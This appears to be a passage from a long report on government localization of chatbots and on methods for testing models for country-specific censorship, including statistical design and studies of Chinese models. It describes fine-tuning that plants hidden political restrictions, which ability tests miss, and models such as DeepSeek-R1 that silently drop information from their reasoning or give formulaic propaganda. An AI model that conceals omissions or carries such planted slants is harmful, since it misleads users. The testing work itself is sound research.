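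OpenAI has updated the Spec since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 December 2025 added principles for users under 18. Another, on 18 August 2026, covered teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises in questions, and how a model should describe its own limits. Neither note mentions localization, so the exception for legal compliance is probably still in the Spec. But both notes also refer to small edits without listing them, so confirming this requires checking the current text.

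*Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that OpenAI had earlier decided not to announce every update to the Model Spec in a blog post, and OpenAI set up a public repository for new versions. A tester should record which version was in force on the day of the test, because a later one may contain a different promise.

### Whether the promises reach a government's version

The reported UAE version is for the government's own use, so OpenAI's consumer promises probably do not cover it. OpenAI encourages API customers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow those promises but does not require them to. The promises about objectivity and notices would therefore not apply to the version that people most feared would follow a political line.

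If a ministry used the API, its instructions would have a developer's authority and would outrank the model's default of objectivity. The ministry could tell the model to defend government policy in every answer, and the model should comply unless a root rule or system instruction forbade it. OpenAI's usage policies would still apply.

The ministry's instruction might conflict with OpenAI's promise against large-scale manipulation, which covers every deployment. A chatbot that gave millions of people only the government's view could break that promise. But the promise has no threshold for when a one-sided answer becomes manipulation, so OpenAI and its critics could interpret it differently.

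In March 2026 OpenAI also pointed to its commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. That commitment would not rule out doing the same through fine-tuning, although the broader rule on localization would limit that in consumer products.

OpenAI used the Estonian pilot as its example of localization but did not specify whether the consumer promises cover it. The pilot uses ChatGPT Edu, which serves schools and universities, and this suggests that it counts as an organization's subscription.

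OpenAI's safeguard for people who use these other versions is the regular ChatGPT, where they can "always access a transparent experience". This works only if the regular version is available and people are free to use it. According to Albergotti, OpenAI intended to keep it available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. An official whose employer permits only the government's version could not use the regular one at work.

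### How an outsider could test the promises

Most of the consumer promises are specific enough to test. The broader promises are harder to test because outsiders rarely have access to a government's version or the contract for it.

| Promise | Possible test | Result that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Substance and balance stay the same | Put factual questions to ChatGPT inside and outside the country, and list the facts in each answer | Local answers repeatedly lack facts that the others contain, and no legal duty explains the gap |
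| ChatGPT marks legally required omissions | Ask about subjects that local law restricts | Answers repeatedly omit restricted facts without a notice, or the notice gives no type or reason |
| ChatGPT marks additions | Look for statements that appear only in local answers | An official claim regularly appears there without a label |
| Safety-critical information stays accessible | Ask for urgent advice on a restricted subject, such as HIV prevention where the law restricts discussion of homosexuality | Local answers leave out advice that people need to avoid serious harm |
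| No system messages against objectivity in OpenAI's own products | Examine published or leaked system messages | A message tells ChatGPT to favor a government |
| No persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Examine contracts and instructions, or test the government's version if someone grants access | An agency uses the model to identify critics for arrest, for example |
| Privacy | Examine contracts and how OpenAI handles data, since answers reveal little | OpenAI lets officials browse users' conversations without safeguards |

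Suppose a country forbids criticism of its ruler, and a court there has jailed a poet. Outside the country, ChatGPT usually mentions the date, charge and sentence, the content of the poem, and the protests by human rights groups. Inside the country, it usually leaves out the poem's content and the protests. If these shorter answers carry no notice, OpenAI has broken its promise to disclose omissions. If they state that local law requires ChatGPT to leave out criticism of the ruler, OpenAI has kept that promise, even though users there learn less than users elsewhere. If they also claim that the poet endangered national unity, without marking this as an addition, OpenAI has broken its separate promise to identify added content.

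A single answer without the notice would prove little, because it could be an error. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target and acknowledges that its models do not fully follow it, partly because training can lag behind changes to the text. If the notice were missing in most of a hundred repetitions, users would not be getting what OpenAI promised, though the cause could still be poor training rather than a secret agreement.

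Some techniques also make notices easier to provide. If a filter removes a sentence, the service has a record of the removal and can attach a standard notice. A fine-tuned model may never write the sentence, so the filter has nothing to detect, and OpenAI would also have to train the model to announce the omission.

A notice that a model has left something out does not prove that a law required the omission. When the Oversight Board asked models for criticism of governments, some cited policies that apparently did not exist. Testers should check the notice against the country's law and repeat the question where that law does not apply.

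*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Spec. Outsiders could start by running the scenarios about objectivity on the regular ChatGPT and on a localized version. They would need to add questions about the laws and disputes of the country concerned, because the set uses a small number of examples to cover as much of the Spec as possible.

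### What the Oversight Board wants companies to publish

When tests find that a model answers differently by country, the company can disclose any government request behind the difference. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) recommends that AI companies disclose such requests at every stage, from training and fine-tuning to checks before and after release. Under this recommendation, if the UAE asked OpenAI to fine-tune a model toward the monarchy's political line, OpenAI would have to explain how it responded, whether or not it agreed.

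The Board bases its argument on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under Principle 23, companies should look for ways to honor human rights when local demands conflict with them. They are responsible under Principle 19 for addressing harm linked to them through a business relationship. The Board concludes that a developer also has duties when a customer, including a government, builds a product on its model.

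| The Board's recommendation | What companies have published or promised |
|---|---|
| Disclose government requests that affect models and explain the response | Meta, Google and X have pages on government requests, but these grew out of social media and search |
| Publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law | OpenAI has published its red lines, with an exception for legal compliance in its rule on localization |
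| Tell users when a law, company policy, official request or informal pressure affects an answer, and name the jurisdiction and restriction | OpenAI promises notices for legally required omissions in its consumer products, with the type of information and the reason |
| Find and correct restrictions that models have learned unintentionally | OpenAI has published tests of its models against the Spec |
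| Inform companies and governments that build on the model | OpenAI has published the Spec, but does not require these customers to follow its consumer promises |

OpenAI's notices would meet only part of the Board's third recommendation. A user given only "legal requirements" as the reason would not learn which country's law applied or what it prohibited. OpenAI also promised notices only for legal omissions, so that promise would not cover changes made at a government's informal request, such as a minister telephoning to ask for more favorable answers. The promise to preserve the balance of facts would still apply, but users would have to discover the change themselves.

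Social media companies have shown that more disclosure is possible. According to the Oversight Board, in 2024 Meta began following the board's advice to tell users when it removed their posts because of a government request. A removed post is easier to explain than a restricted AI answer, because users know what their post said but never see the answer a chatbot would have given without the restriction.

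AI developers publish much less about governments. Mchangama found that technology companies' transparency initiatives left out requests to censor AI, and this is still the largest gap. Anthropic documents the system prompts of its Claude apps, which could reveal a political instruction placed there but not one trained into the weights. OpenAI's Spec describes the company's intentions but not what governments have asked for. Several developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, tell users to obey local laws, but the Board found it unclear what the companies themselves do when those laws violate human rights.

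Disclosure also depends on the company knowing that a restriction exists. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Board, argues that many of the refusals the Board found could result from inadequate checks rather than deliberate censorship. In such a case, a report on government requests would be empty even if the model had learned to treat a king as a forbidden subject. The Board therefore also wants companies to look for restrictions that nobody requested.

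### The dispute over localization

Supporters of localization argue that a company has to obey the law where it operates. If OpenAI refused to restrict anything, a government could block ChatGPT, and people would lose a tool they mostly use for work, study and everyday questions. Albergotti notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have long censored content to operate in some countries.

This is a strong argument for obeying a specific legal order, but a weaker one for building whatever a government wants. No law obliges OpenAI to offer the UAE's officials a chatbot with a political line. A company can also challenge a demand, comply with it narrowly or publish it, and the Board wants a policy that sets out when the company will do so. If a company left a country, some people there could still run open-weights models on their own machines, though those models may be weaker and many people lack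 the skills or equipment to use them.

Localization can also make a model more useful. Inception42 says leading models still have gaps in their knowledge of Arabic dialects and culture, which matter in government services and legal work. Few countries can afford to train a competitive model, so adapting an existing one may be their only way to get a good one. A company could improve a model's Arabic without making its answers about a monarchy more favorable. But OpenAI's description of localization includes "cultural norms and values" as well as language and law, and a government may regard respect for its ruler as one of those norms.

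Critics mainly fear that a state will control what people learn. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, because people use AI-generated text in every part of society. When OpenAI announced its program for countries, it said that democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. A chatbot that promoted a monarchy's political line would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

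The UAE is also a source of investment for OpenAI, as well as a customer. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking more money when Semafor published its report. These financial ties give OpenAI a reason to keep the UAE satisfied and outsiders a reason to want the terms published, but they do not prove that OpenAI made political concessions.

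Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media because models are unpredictable, users can trick them into ignoring restrictions, and dissidents can spread modified models small enough to run on a phone. These are good reasons to doubt that a state could suppress a fact completely. People are less protected when they ask about a tax form or a history lesson and have no reason to suspect that the answer is incomplete.

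Critics also object that users cannot see what a model leaves out. OpenAI's notices address this objection directly. If ChatGPT tells a user that the law forbids it from discussing gay rights, the user at least learns that something was left out and can look elsewhere. Someone using a government's version may get no such notice, because OpenAI does not require its customers to give one.

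## How to design a fair comparison

Suppose a tester suspects that a chatbot refuses more political questions from users in country A than from users in country B. The table lists the steps of a fair test in order.

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose sensitive questions and control questions | Mistaking general caution or weak language skills for a restriction on a subject |
| 2. Translate the questions if necessary, and have native speakers check them | Differences in meaning or tone |
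| 3. Fix the model version and settings, and switch off web search and memory | Silent updates, local search results and personalization |
| 4. Change one condition | Several possible causes for the same difference |
| 5. Ask each question several times | Random variation |
| 6. Run both conditions at the same time | Updates and news events between the two runs |
| 7. Score the answers without knowing the condition | Scorers who find what they expect |

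### Choosing and translating the questions

Fixed templates keep questions comparable. For example, the Oversight Board asked every model for a limerick satirizing an official or institution and changed only the target and the country, so the length and difficulty of the task stayed about the same.

A prompt's wording should not provoke a refusal by itself. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia, because its encyclopedic tone gives a model little reason to refuse apart from the subject. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. However, few people ask a chatbot to repeat encyclopedia passages, and a model may copy a sentence it would not write itself.

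A control question should require the same skills as the sensitive one. If the sensitive question asks for a limerick in Thai about the king, the control could ask for one about Bangkok's traffic. A model with poor Thai will struggle with both, while a model that avoids the king will write only the one about traffic.

Testers often try out many questions and keep those that show the largest differences. This exaggerates the result, because some of those differences were luck. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training changes a model's behavior, choosing two kinds of behavior after a trial run and then writing new questions for the real test. For one of the behaviors, the effect shrank from about 18 percentage points in the trial to 12 in the real test.

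If the test uses several languages, a translator can easily turn a neutral word for a protest into the government's word for a riot, and the model may then react to that word. Lipphardt and colleagues translated their questions by machine and had 12 native speakers from the countries concerned check them, which led to only minor edits. The control questions need the same check, since a clumsily translated one can also produce a strange answer.

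### Keeping everything else the same

Companies often update a model without changing its name, so testers should request a dated version where the API offers one. The Oversight Board published the exact version names of its ten models, most of which included a date or version number. If an app doesn't let users choose a version, testers can record the date and the model name shown on screen. They can also use statistical tests to check whether two access routes serve the same model.

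When web search is on, a chatbot may find different pages in each country, and its answers may differ because local news coverage differs. Testers should turn search off or save the pages the chatbot used. Chatbots may also remember earlier conversations or adapt to an account's settings, so testers should use new accounts with identical settings and start a new conversation for each question.

The temperature (the randomness of the word choice) should normally stay at its default. Setting it to zero makes the answers more stable but can hide a difference between countries. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that at temperature zero, a model always gives its more likely answer to a simple true-or-false question. If a chatbot refuses a question 40% of the time in country A and 20% in country B at the default temperature, a tester using temperature zero might see no refusals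 in either.

Many models can also reason step by step before they answer, and turning this setting on or off can greatly change their behavior. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on correct advice. The two behaved alike with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers to questions about its own self-interest 30 percentage points less often. If an app uses reasoning and the API's default settings don't, comparing them changes two conditions at once.

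Some settings should depend on what the tester wants to know. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud companies' optional content filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. These settings are sensible for studying the models themselves, but an app may use a filter and a different system prompt, so its refusal rate could be higher or lower.

### Repeating questions and timing the test

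A chatbot can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open-weights models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, across four temperatures. Each response was scored as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the score changed at least once. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5–12% of the requests, partly because the model that scored the answers was inconsistent.

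At temperature 1, a common default, a single answer from one of these models matched its usual result only about 90% of the time. With three answers, the figure rose to about 95%. Results were steadier for requests that the models clearly recognized as harmful than for borderline ones, such as requests for copyrighted text. Political questions are often borderline too, so a test of political restrictions probably needs more repeats than a test about bombs. The Oversight Board asked each question five times. Lipphardt and colleagues did not repeat their questions because of the cost, and they list this as a limitation.

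The two conditions should also run at the same time. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that sends models the same requests at regular intervals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more material related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse material on medication abortion. The researchers classed both changes as unannounced. A tester who questioned GPT-4.1 from one country in July and from another in late August could easily have mistaken the first change for an effect of location. To avoid this, testers can send each question from both countries within minutes of each other and randomize the order of the questions.

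Before comparing countries, a tester should compare a country with itself. Kaplan calls this a null test. He samples the same model twice under identical conditions, so any difference must be noise. He ran the test on 40 model configurations using one set of questions. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. If a null test on a chatbot shows differences of 10 points, some condition is still uncontrolled, and a 10-point difference between countries is weak evidence that the country affects the answers.

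Some questions will produce an error message instead of an answer. The Oversight Board planned to collect 14,000 answers and lost 476 to technical failures, even after repeated attempts. It checked that the failures did not cluster in a way that suggested censorship. Testers should make the same check, because a service can block a question by returning an error.

### Scoring refusals and evasive answers

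A fair comparison starts with written criteria for judging the answers, and these must fit the question. The Oversight Board counted a protest flyer as a refusal if it was neutral about its target, because the user had asked for criticism. It also counted an answer as a refusal if it gave equal reasons for yes and no when the user had asked for one or the other.

People judge difficult answers best, but they cannot read hundreds of thousands of them, so researchers have people label a sample and use a model to label the rest. The Board developed its automatic scorers on 1,090 answers and tested them on 390 others. Two reviewers labeled each of the 390 without seeing each other's decision or the model's. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.964, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The automatic scorers missed 5 refusals and wrongly labeled 5 other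 answers as refusals, so they were right on about 97% of the answers.

The percentage of answers on which two judges agree can be misleading. In Larsen's study, two AI judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both scored, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.62. Because the models refused most requests, judges who assigned the same labels equally often, but at random, would have agreed on about 71% of the answers. The result also depended on the judge. For the same model, one judge found changing results on 32% of requests and the other on 27%.

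Scorers should not know which condition an answer came from. In a test of user location, the tester can remove the country labels and shuffle the answers. In a test of languages, the tester can hide the original language by translating all the answers into one language, but the translation may also change a carefully vague phrase. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same on both sides of a comparison. They are not the same if the judge is a model that recognizes refusals better in English than in Zulu, so the tester has to check the model's accuracy in each language separately.

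Evasive answers are much harder to score than refusals. A refusal is usually explicit, but a scorer can recognize an omission only by knowing what a full answer would contain. When Lipphardt and colleagues used three commercial models to detect refusals, the average rates differed by less than 3 percentage points. For evasive answers, the rates were about 16% and 17% with two of these models, but 54% with a classifier the researchers had trained themselves.

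Lipphardt and colleagues trust their classifier because two people examined more than 12,000 classifications and found it right about evasive answers 91% of the time. But much of the gap may come from the definition. When a user called gay people a burden to society and the model disagreed politely, the classifier counted the reply as evasive, although many readers would call it a direct answer. Much of its training also contrasted replies to offensive prompts with replies to harmless ones, so it may partly be detecting the subject of a prompt rather than evasion. Its low evasion rate of 13% for a model without safety restrictions suggests that it doesn't detect only the subject. Comparing evasion rates from two studies with different scorers therefore reveals very little.

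Noels and colleagues measured omissions in descriptions of political figures. No list exists of everything a good description must contain, so they counted an omission when a model left out something that enough of the other models mentioned. This method works well when one model omits a fact but fails when most of them do. They also separated refusals from invented biographies by giving the scoring model each person's Wikipedia page. About 3% of the answers were refusals and 9% were inventions, so counting the inventions as censorship too would have almost quadrupled the rate.

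A simple way to compare one chatbot's answers in two countries is to list, before the test, the facts that a full answer to each question should contain. Scorers then count how many of those facts appear in each answer. If answers in country A regularly contain three of eight facts and those in country B contain seven, the difference is clear even without agreement on what counts as evasive.

### The difference in differences

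Suppose the tester asks 200 sensitive questions and 200 control questions in each country and finds the following refusal rates in this invented example.

| | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Control questions | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

Users in country A receive more refusals on both kinds of question. Something general, such as a more cautious model, may explain part of the gap. The difference in differences removes this part by subtracting the gap on the control questions:

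(sensitive A − sensitive B) − (control A − control B) = (30 − 18) − (5 − 4) = 11 points

The next step is to calculate how far chance could have moved this estimate. A refusal rate *p* from *n* answers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of the four rates add up, and the square root of the total is the standard error:

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 200] ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points

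The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 2 to 20 points, so the data are compatible with both a trivial difference and a very large one. This interval is calculated as if all 800 answers were independent. That would be reasonable if the tester had drawn a new random set of questions for each of the four cells and asked each question once.

The test is also rather small. A tester has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, a rule that Kaplan applies to his own tests. Here that is about 13 points, and a tester would miss a true difference of 11 points about a third of the time. Detecting a difference half as large as 13 points with the same 80% chance would take four times as many questions.

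The method assumes that, without a special restriction, refusal rates would differ between countries by the same number of points for both kinds of question. This assumption can fail when the starting rates are far apart. Suppose the chatbot is twice as likely to refuse any question in country A. Refusals would rise from 18% to 36% on sensitive questions and from 4% to 8% on controls. The difference in differences would be 14 points, even though the chatbot does not single out politics.

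A second set of controls helps with this problem. These could be political questions about a distant country, which no law in country A restricts but which the chatbot refuses about as often as the test questions in country B. If the refusal rate for these controls also doubles in country A, general caution is the better explanation. A chatbot can also refuse controls too often. The models the Oversight Board tested refused more than 90% of requests involving violence, regardless of country, so a restriction could add few refusals.

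### Asking the same questions in both conditions

Most testers ask the chatbot the same questions in both countries, so the two sets of answers are not independent. A question that is provocative in one country is usually provocative in the other. The right method is a paired analysis, which compares the two answers to each question before averaging the differences.

In the invented example, suppose the chatbot refuses 30 of the 200 sensitive questions in both countries, 30 only in A, 6 only in B, and 134 in neither. Each question gets a score of 1 if the chatbot refuses it only in A, −1 if only in B, and 0 otherwise. The average is 24/200, or 12 percentage points, as before. Of the 200 control questions, it refuses 6 in both countries, 4 only in A, 2 only in B, and 188 in neither, so the average is again 1 point.

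The estimate is still 11 points, but its standard error now depends on how much these scores vary between questions. The standard error falls from 4.7 to about 3.1 points, and the interval narrows to about 5 to 17 points. The tester gains this precision without adding questions, because differences between easy and provocative questions no longer add noise. Miller recommends paired analysis wherever possible, since even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

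Repeats need different treatment because five answers to one question can give less information than single answers to five questions. Suppose the tester had asked only 40 questions of each kind, five times each. Every cell would still hold 200 answers, and the first calculation would still give a standard error of 4.7 points. But if the chatbot always treated a given question the same way, the four extra answers to each question would add no information. The true standard error would be about 10.5 points, and the interval would run from about −10 to 32.

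When researchers ask a chatbot the same question five times for each country, the answers tend to be similar, so they shouldn't be counted as five independent results. The simplest solution is to average the scores for the five answers, so that each question contributes one score per country. Another is to calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity among related answers. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as those calculated the usual way.

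Translations and paraphrases cause the same problem. Another of Miller's examples is a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, where the clustered error was almost twice the usual one. Kaplan worded each of his main questions in six ways but counted the six versions as one question. Having few countries can also limit a comparison. The Oversight Board asked for up to 4,000 critical flyers and poems, but these concerned only ten countries and territories. Its analysis allowed for differences between them and produced a wide interval, with the odds of a refusal between about 3 and 27 times as high for the restrictive ones as for the others.

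Repeating each question is still useful because it reduces the random variation in that question's score. In one of Miller's examples, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the result by a third, and collecting six cuts it by five-ninths. Repeats can't cut the variance in that example by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few repeats, a tester with money left should spend it on new questions.

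### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who makes enough comparisons will find a difference by chance. Suppose the tester compares ten countries with country B, and the chatbot treats them all alike. At the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%.

The usual protection uses the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the p-value threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten countries each p-value must be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. In the invented example, the first calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02, which passes if A is the only country tested but fails if A is one of ten. The paired analysis gives about 0.0005, which passes in both cases.

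Lipphardt and colleagues used Holm's correction, which protects against false positives as well as the Bonferroni correction does but misses fewer real differences. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. Once a p-value isn't below its threshold, the tester treats that comparison and all the remaining ones as unproven.

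Comparisons that a tester tried but did not report still count toward the total. Someone who looks at ten countries, five subjects and two ways of scoring has made 100 comparisons, even if the article mentions only one. Kaplan fixed the main comparison of each experiment before running it and labeled later analyses as exploratory. Testers can do the same by publishing their main comparison in advance.

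These corrections don't fix a p-value calculated by counting repeats of a question as new questions, so testers have to deal with the repeats first. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, provides these methods so that testers don't need to program them from scratch.

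## Comparing the app, the API and the downloaded model

A tester can ask the same question through a company's app, through its API and on a downloaded copy of its model. Each route leaves out some parts of the service, so if the answers differ, the restriction is probably in a part that one of the routes lacks.

### Where a restriction can act

State censorship can restrict a model's answers through its training text. A model trained on what remains after deletions, alterations and self-censorship may be less likely to express the prohibited views, even if its developer never intended this. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*.

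Fine-tuning can then teach the model to refuse a subject or repeat an official position, and it takes few examples. For *R1dacted*, researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 examples used to fine-tune a small model. The model then censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores changed little, so an ordinary ability test would not have revealed the restriction.

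The other restrictions act when a user sends a question. A Chinese company's app can first check the user's account and network. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese services commonly require a phone number from a short list of countries, often only mainland China. When Lipphardt and colleagues contacted the APIs of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from Cuba and Iran, the services replied that they were not available there.

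If the user passes these checks, a filter can examine the question. The service then adds its system prompt and may search the web, and it can leave certain pages out of the results. Finally, the model writes an answer, which a filter can also examine.

| Where a restriction can act | Developer's app | Developer's API | Another company's server | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
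| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the host may train the model further | Yes |
| System prompt | The developer's | Usually the customer's | Usually the customer's | Only the tester's |
| Web search | Often | If the customer switches it on | If the host offers it | Only if the tester adds it |
| Filters on questions and answers | Possible | Possible | The host's own, if any | Only if the tester adds them |
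| Account and network checks | Yes | Yes | The host's own | None while the model runs |

If the downloaded copy refuses a question when run without any special instructions, the cause is the training data or fine-tuning. If the copy answers but the API refuses, the cause may be a filter, hidden instructions or different weights. If only the app refuses, the likely causes are its system prompt, its web search, a stricter filter or the user's account.

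A restriction in the weights can also hide a filter. When the model itself refuses, the filter has nothing to block, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the service has no filter.

### Filters in five Chinese services

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues studied the web versions of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They wrote 80 questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and put each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, which made 240 prompts. They sent each prompt to each service five times, for 1,200 requests per service. Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of these requests, Kimi 384 and DeepSeek 230. Doubao blocked only 14 of the 240 prompts in any of the five runs.

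The researchers recorded both the text on the screen and the data that each server sent to their browser. The data often showed where the block occurred. For example, Qwen's error messages specify whether the problem was in the question or the answer. When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning. The model had answered, so the restriction was in a filter. DeepSeek's server also sent nearly complete answers before blocking them, which suggests that a filter also removed the answers that disappeared in DW's test.

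When DeepSeek blocked a question, it showed no warning, and the message looked like a refusal by the model. Doubao's stock apology also looked like an ordinary reply. A tester who saw only the screen, and not the server data, could have attributed both messages to the models' training.

Repeating the questions also helped distinguish filters on questions from filters on answers. In all five runs, Qwen blocked the same 33 questions before the model could answer. Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Counting each service separately, the researchers found 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, but only 29 whose answers it blocked every time. The filters may still follow fixed rules, because only some versions of an answer may contain a name or phrase that triggers them.

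Web search made the results harder to interpret. Excluding questions it had already blocked, DeepSeek answered 22% of questions when it completed a search and 88% when it skipped the search. The search results may have brought sensitive material into the answers. But DeepSeek controlled when searches ran, and it may have searched more often for questions that were already sensitive. A tester would have to ask the same questions with search on and off to separate these explanations.

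### DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's service

*R1dacted* looked for restrictions in the published weights of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. It used the term "global censorship" for cases where the model under test and a set of reference models all refuse, as they do when someone asks how to build a bomb. It used "local censorship" for cases where the model under test refuses or evades a question that the reference models answer.

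Questions about a sensitive country can be objectionable for reasons other than politics. The researchers found an existing set of 1,156 prompts about subjects sensitive in China, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. Many were harmful requests that happened to involve China, so a tester who counted only R1's refusals would have mistaken general safety training for political censorship.

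The definition still depends on the choice of reference models. If American developers all avoided a political subject, R1's refusal would count as global. The definition also covers a developer's own policies and beliefs, so local censorship doesn't have to result from a law.

To build a better set, the researchers took 96 categories of sensitive subjects from an archive of articles removed from the Chinese internet, kept by China Digital Times, an independent news organization. They collected questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They dropped every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 questions in English.

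R1's censorship rate on this set is therefore 100% by construction and does not show how often R1 censors questions about China. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and did not select them by R1's response. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialization campaign. These rates are better evidence, but they apply only to subjects known to be sensitive, and the researchers gave no rates for the reference models on the new questions.

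Of the censored answers to the main set, 97.3% were formulaic statements favorable to China, such as a paragraph declaring Taiwan an inseparable part of the country. The other 2.7% were explicit refusals, so a tester who counted only those would have missed almost all of the censorship. In both kinds of answer, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes first.

The researchers also translated the main set of questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Part of the drop from English could be because the researchers chose questions that R1 had already censored in English. If R1 censors a question only some of the time, choosing it this way exaggerates the English rate.

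They then gave the same questions to other models:

| Model and access route | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, through Microsoft's Azure service | 12.9% formulaic answers and 0.5% refusals |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's output, run by the researchers | 0.15–0.30%, depending on the model |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, run without Alibaba's web service | 13 clear refusals in 10,030 questions |

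The smaller models also have "DeepSeek-R1" in their names, but they are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further. Someone who downloads one and finds no restriction has not tested R1 itself. Azure's own settings may have affected the V3 result.

QwQ-32B showed a different pattern from R1. The downloaded model answered almost everything, while Alibaba's web version was much stricter, so most of the restriction seems to come from outside the weights. The researchers gave no rate for the web version, so the size of the gap is unknown.

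All these results concern direct questions. R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarized or translated sensitive articles. A tester who used only those tasks could wrongly conclude that the model's weights contain no restrictions.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

Because R1 displays its reasoning, a tester can also look for omissions without comparing two routes. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 to comment on 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. They used DeepSeek's API and wrote to the model almost entirely in Chinese. For comparison, they added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

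The API blocked four of the sensitive topics with the message "Content Exists Risk" and returned an empty reply for eight more. Together, these were 1.9% of the 646 topics. The error message suggests that the API has a filter too, so testers should not treat it as direct access to the model.

For another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but its final answer contained none. This never happened with the 20 comparison topics, but that is weak evidence on its own, because even if the true rate were 11.1%, a sample of 20 would contain no such case about one time in ten. More convincingly, across all the answers, R1 kept a smaller share of the topic's keywords for sensitive topics than for comparison topics. The difference was statistically significant both for specific events and for broader issues.

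Qiu and colleagues also changed more than the sensitivity of the topic. They asked about a "social issue in China" for the 646 topics but left out "in China" for the other 20, so the mention of China could explain part of the difference. Counting keywords is also a rough measure, since an answer can discuss a topic without using those keywords.

The researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 to find out what R1 had dropped. They treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given and listed the words that appeared only in that reply. The first row covers 360 broad topics, and the second covers 286 specific events.

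| Kind of topic | Examples of words missing from R1's answers |
|---|---|
| Broad issues | "people" (69 times), "government" (66), "leader" (65) |
| Specific events | "policy" (68 times), "fact" (58), "transparency" (52) |

R1 also used some words more often than V3 did. On broad issues, it used "innovation" more often than V3 for 49 topics and less often for 17. The researchers noted that the word is common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and saw R1's use of it as a possible trace of propaganda.

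The lists are less reliable than the keyword results because V3 is a different model with its own restrictions. The words most often missing from R1's answers to broad issues were "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which suit a review of someone else's text. V3 received the reasoning as its prompt, so it may have assessed the reasoning instead of answering the original question. The researchers also didn't publish these lists for the 20 comparison topics.

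Qiu and colleagues found a rate of open refusals far below the censorship rate in *R1dacted*. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods, because *R1dacted* selected questions that R1 censored and counted formulaic answers as well as refusals. Qiu and colleagues suggested that the earlier study had tested smaller models with stricter moderation, but this is wrong, because the high rate came from R1 itself and the smaller models censored almost nothing.

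In the earlier study, R1 skipped its reasoning when it censored an answer, but in Qiu and colleagues' test it produced reasoning for every topic that received a reply. The studies used different questions and languages and accessed the model by different routes, so the results can't show whether DeepSeek's API changed R1's behavior.

### DeepSeek-V3 on two routes

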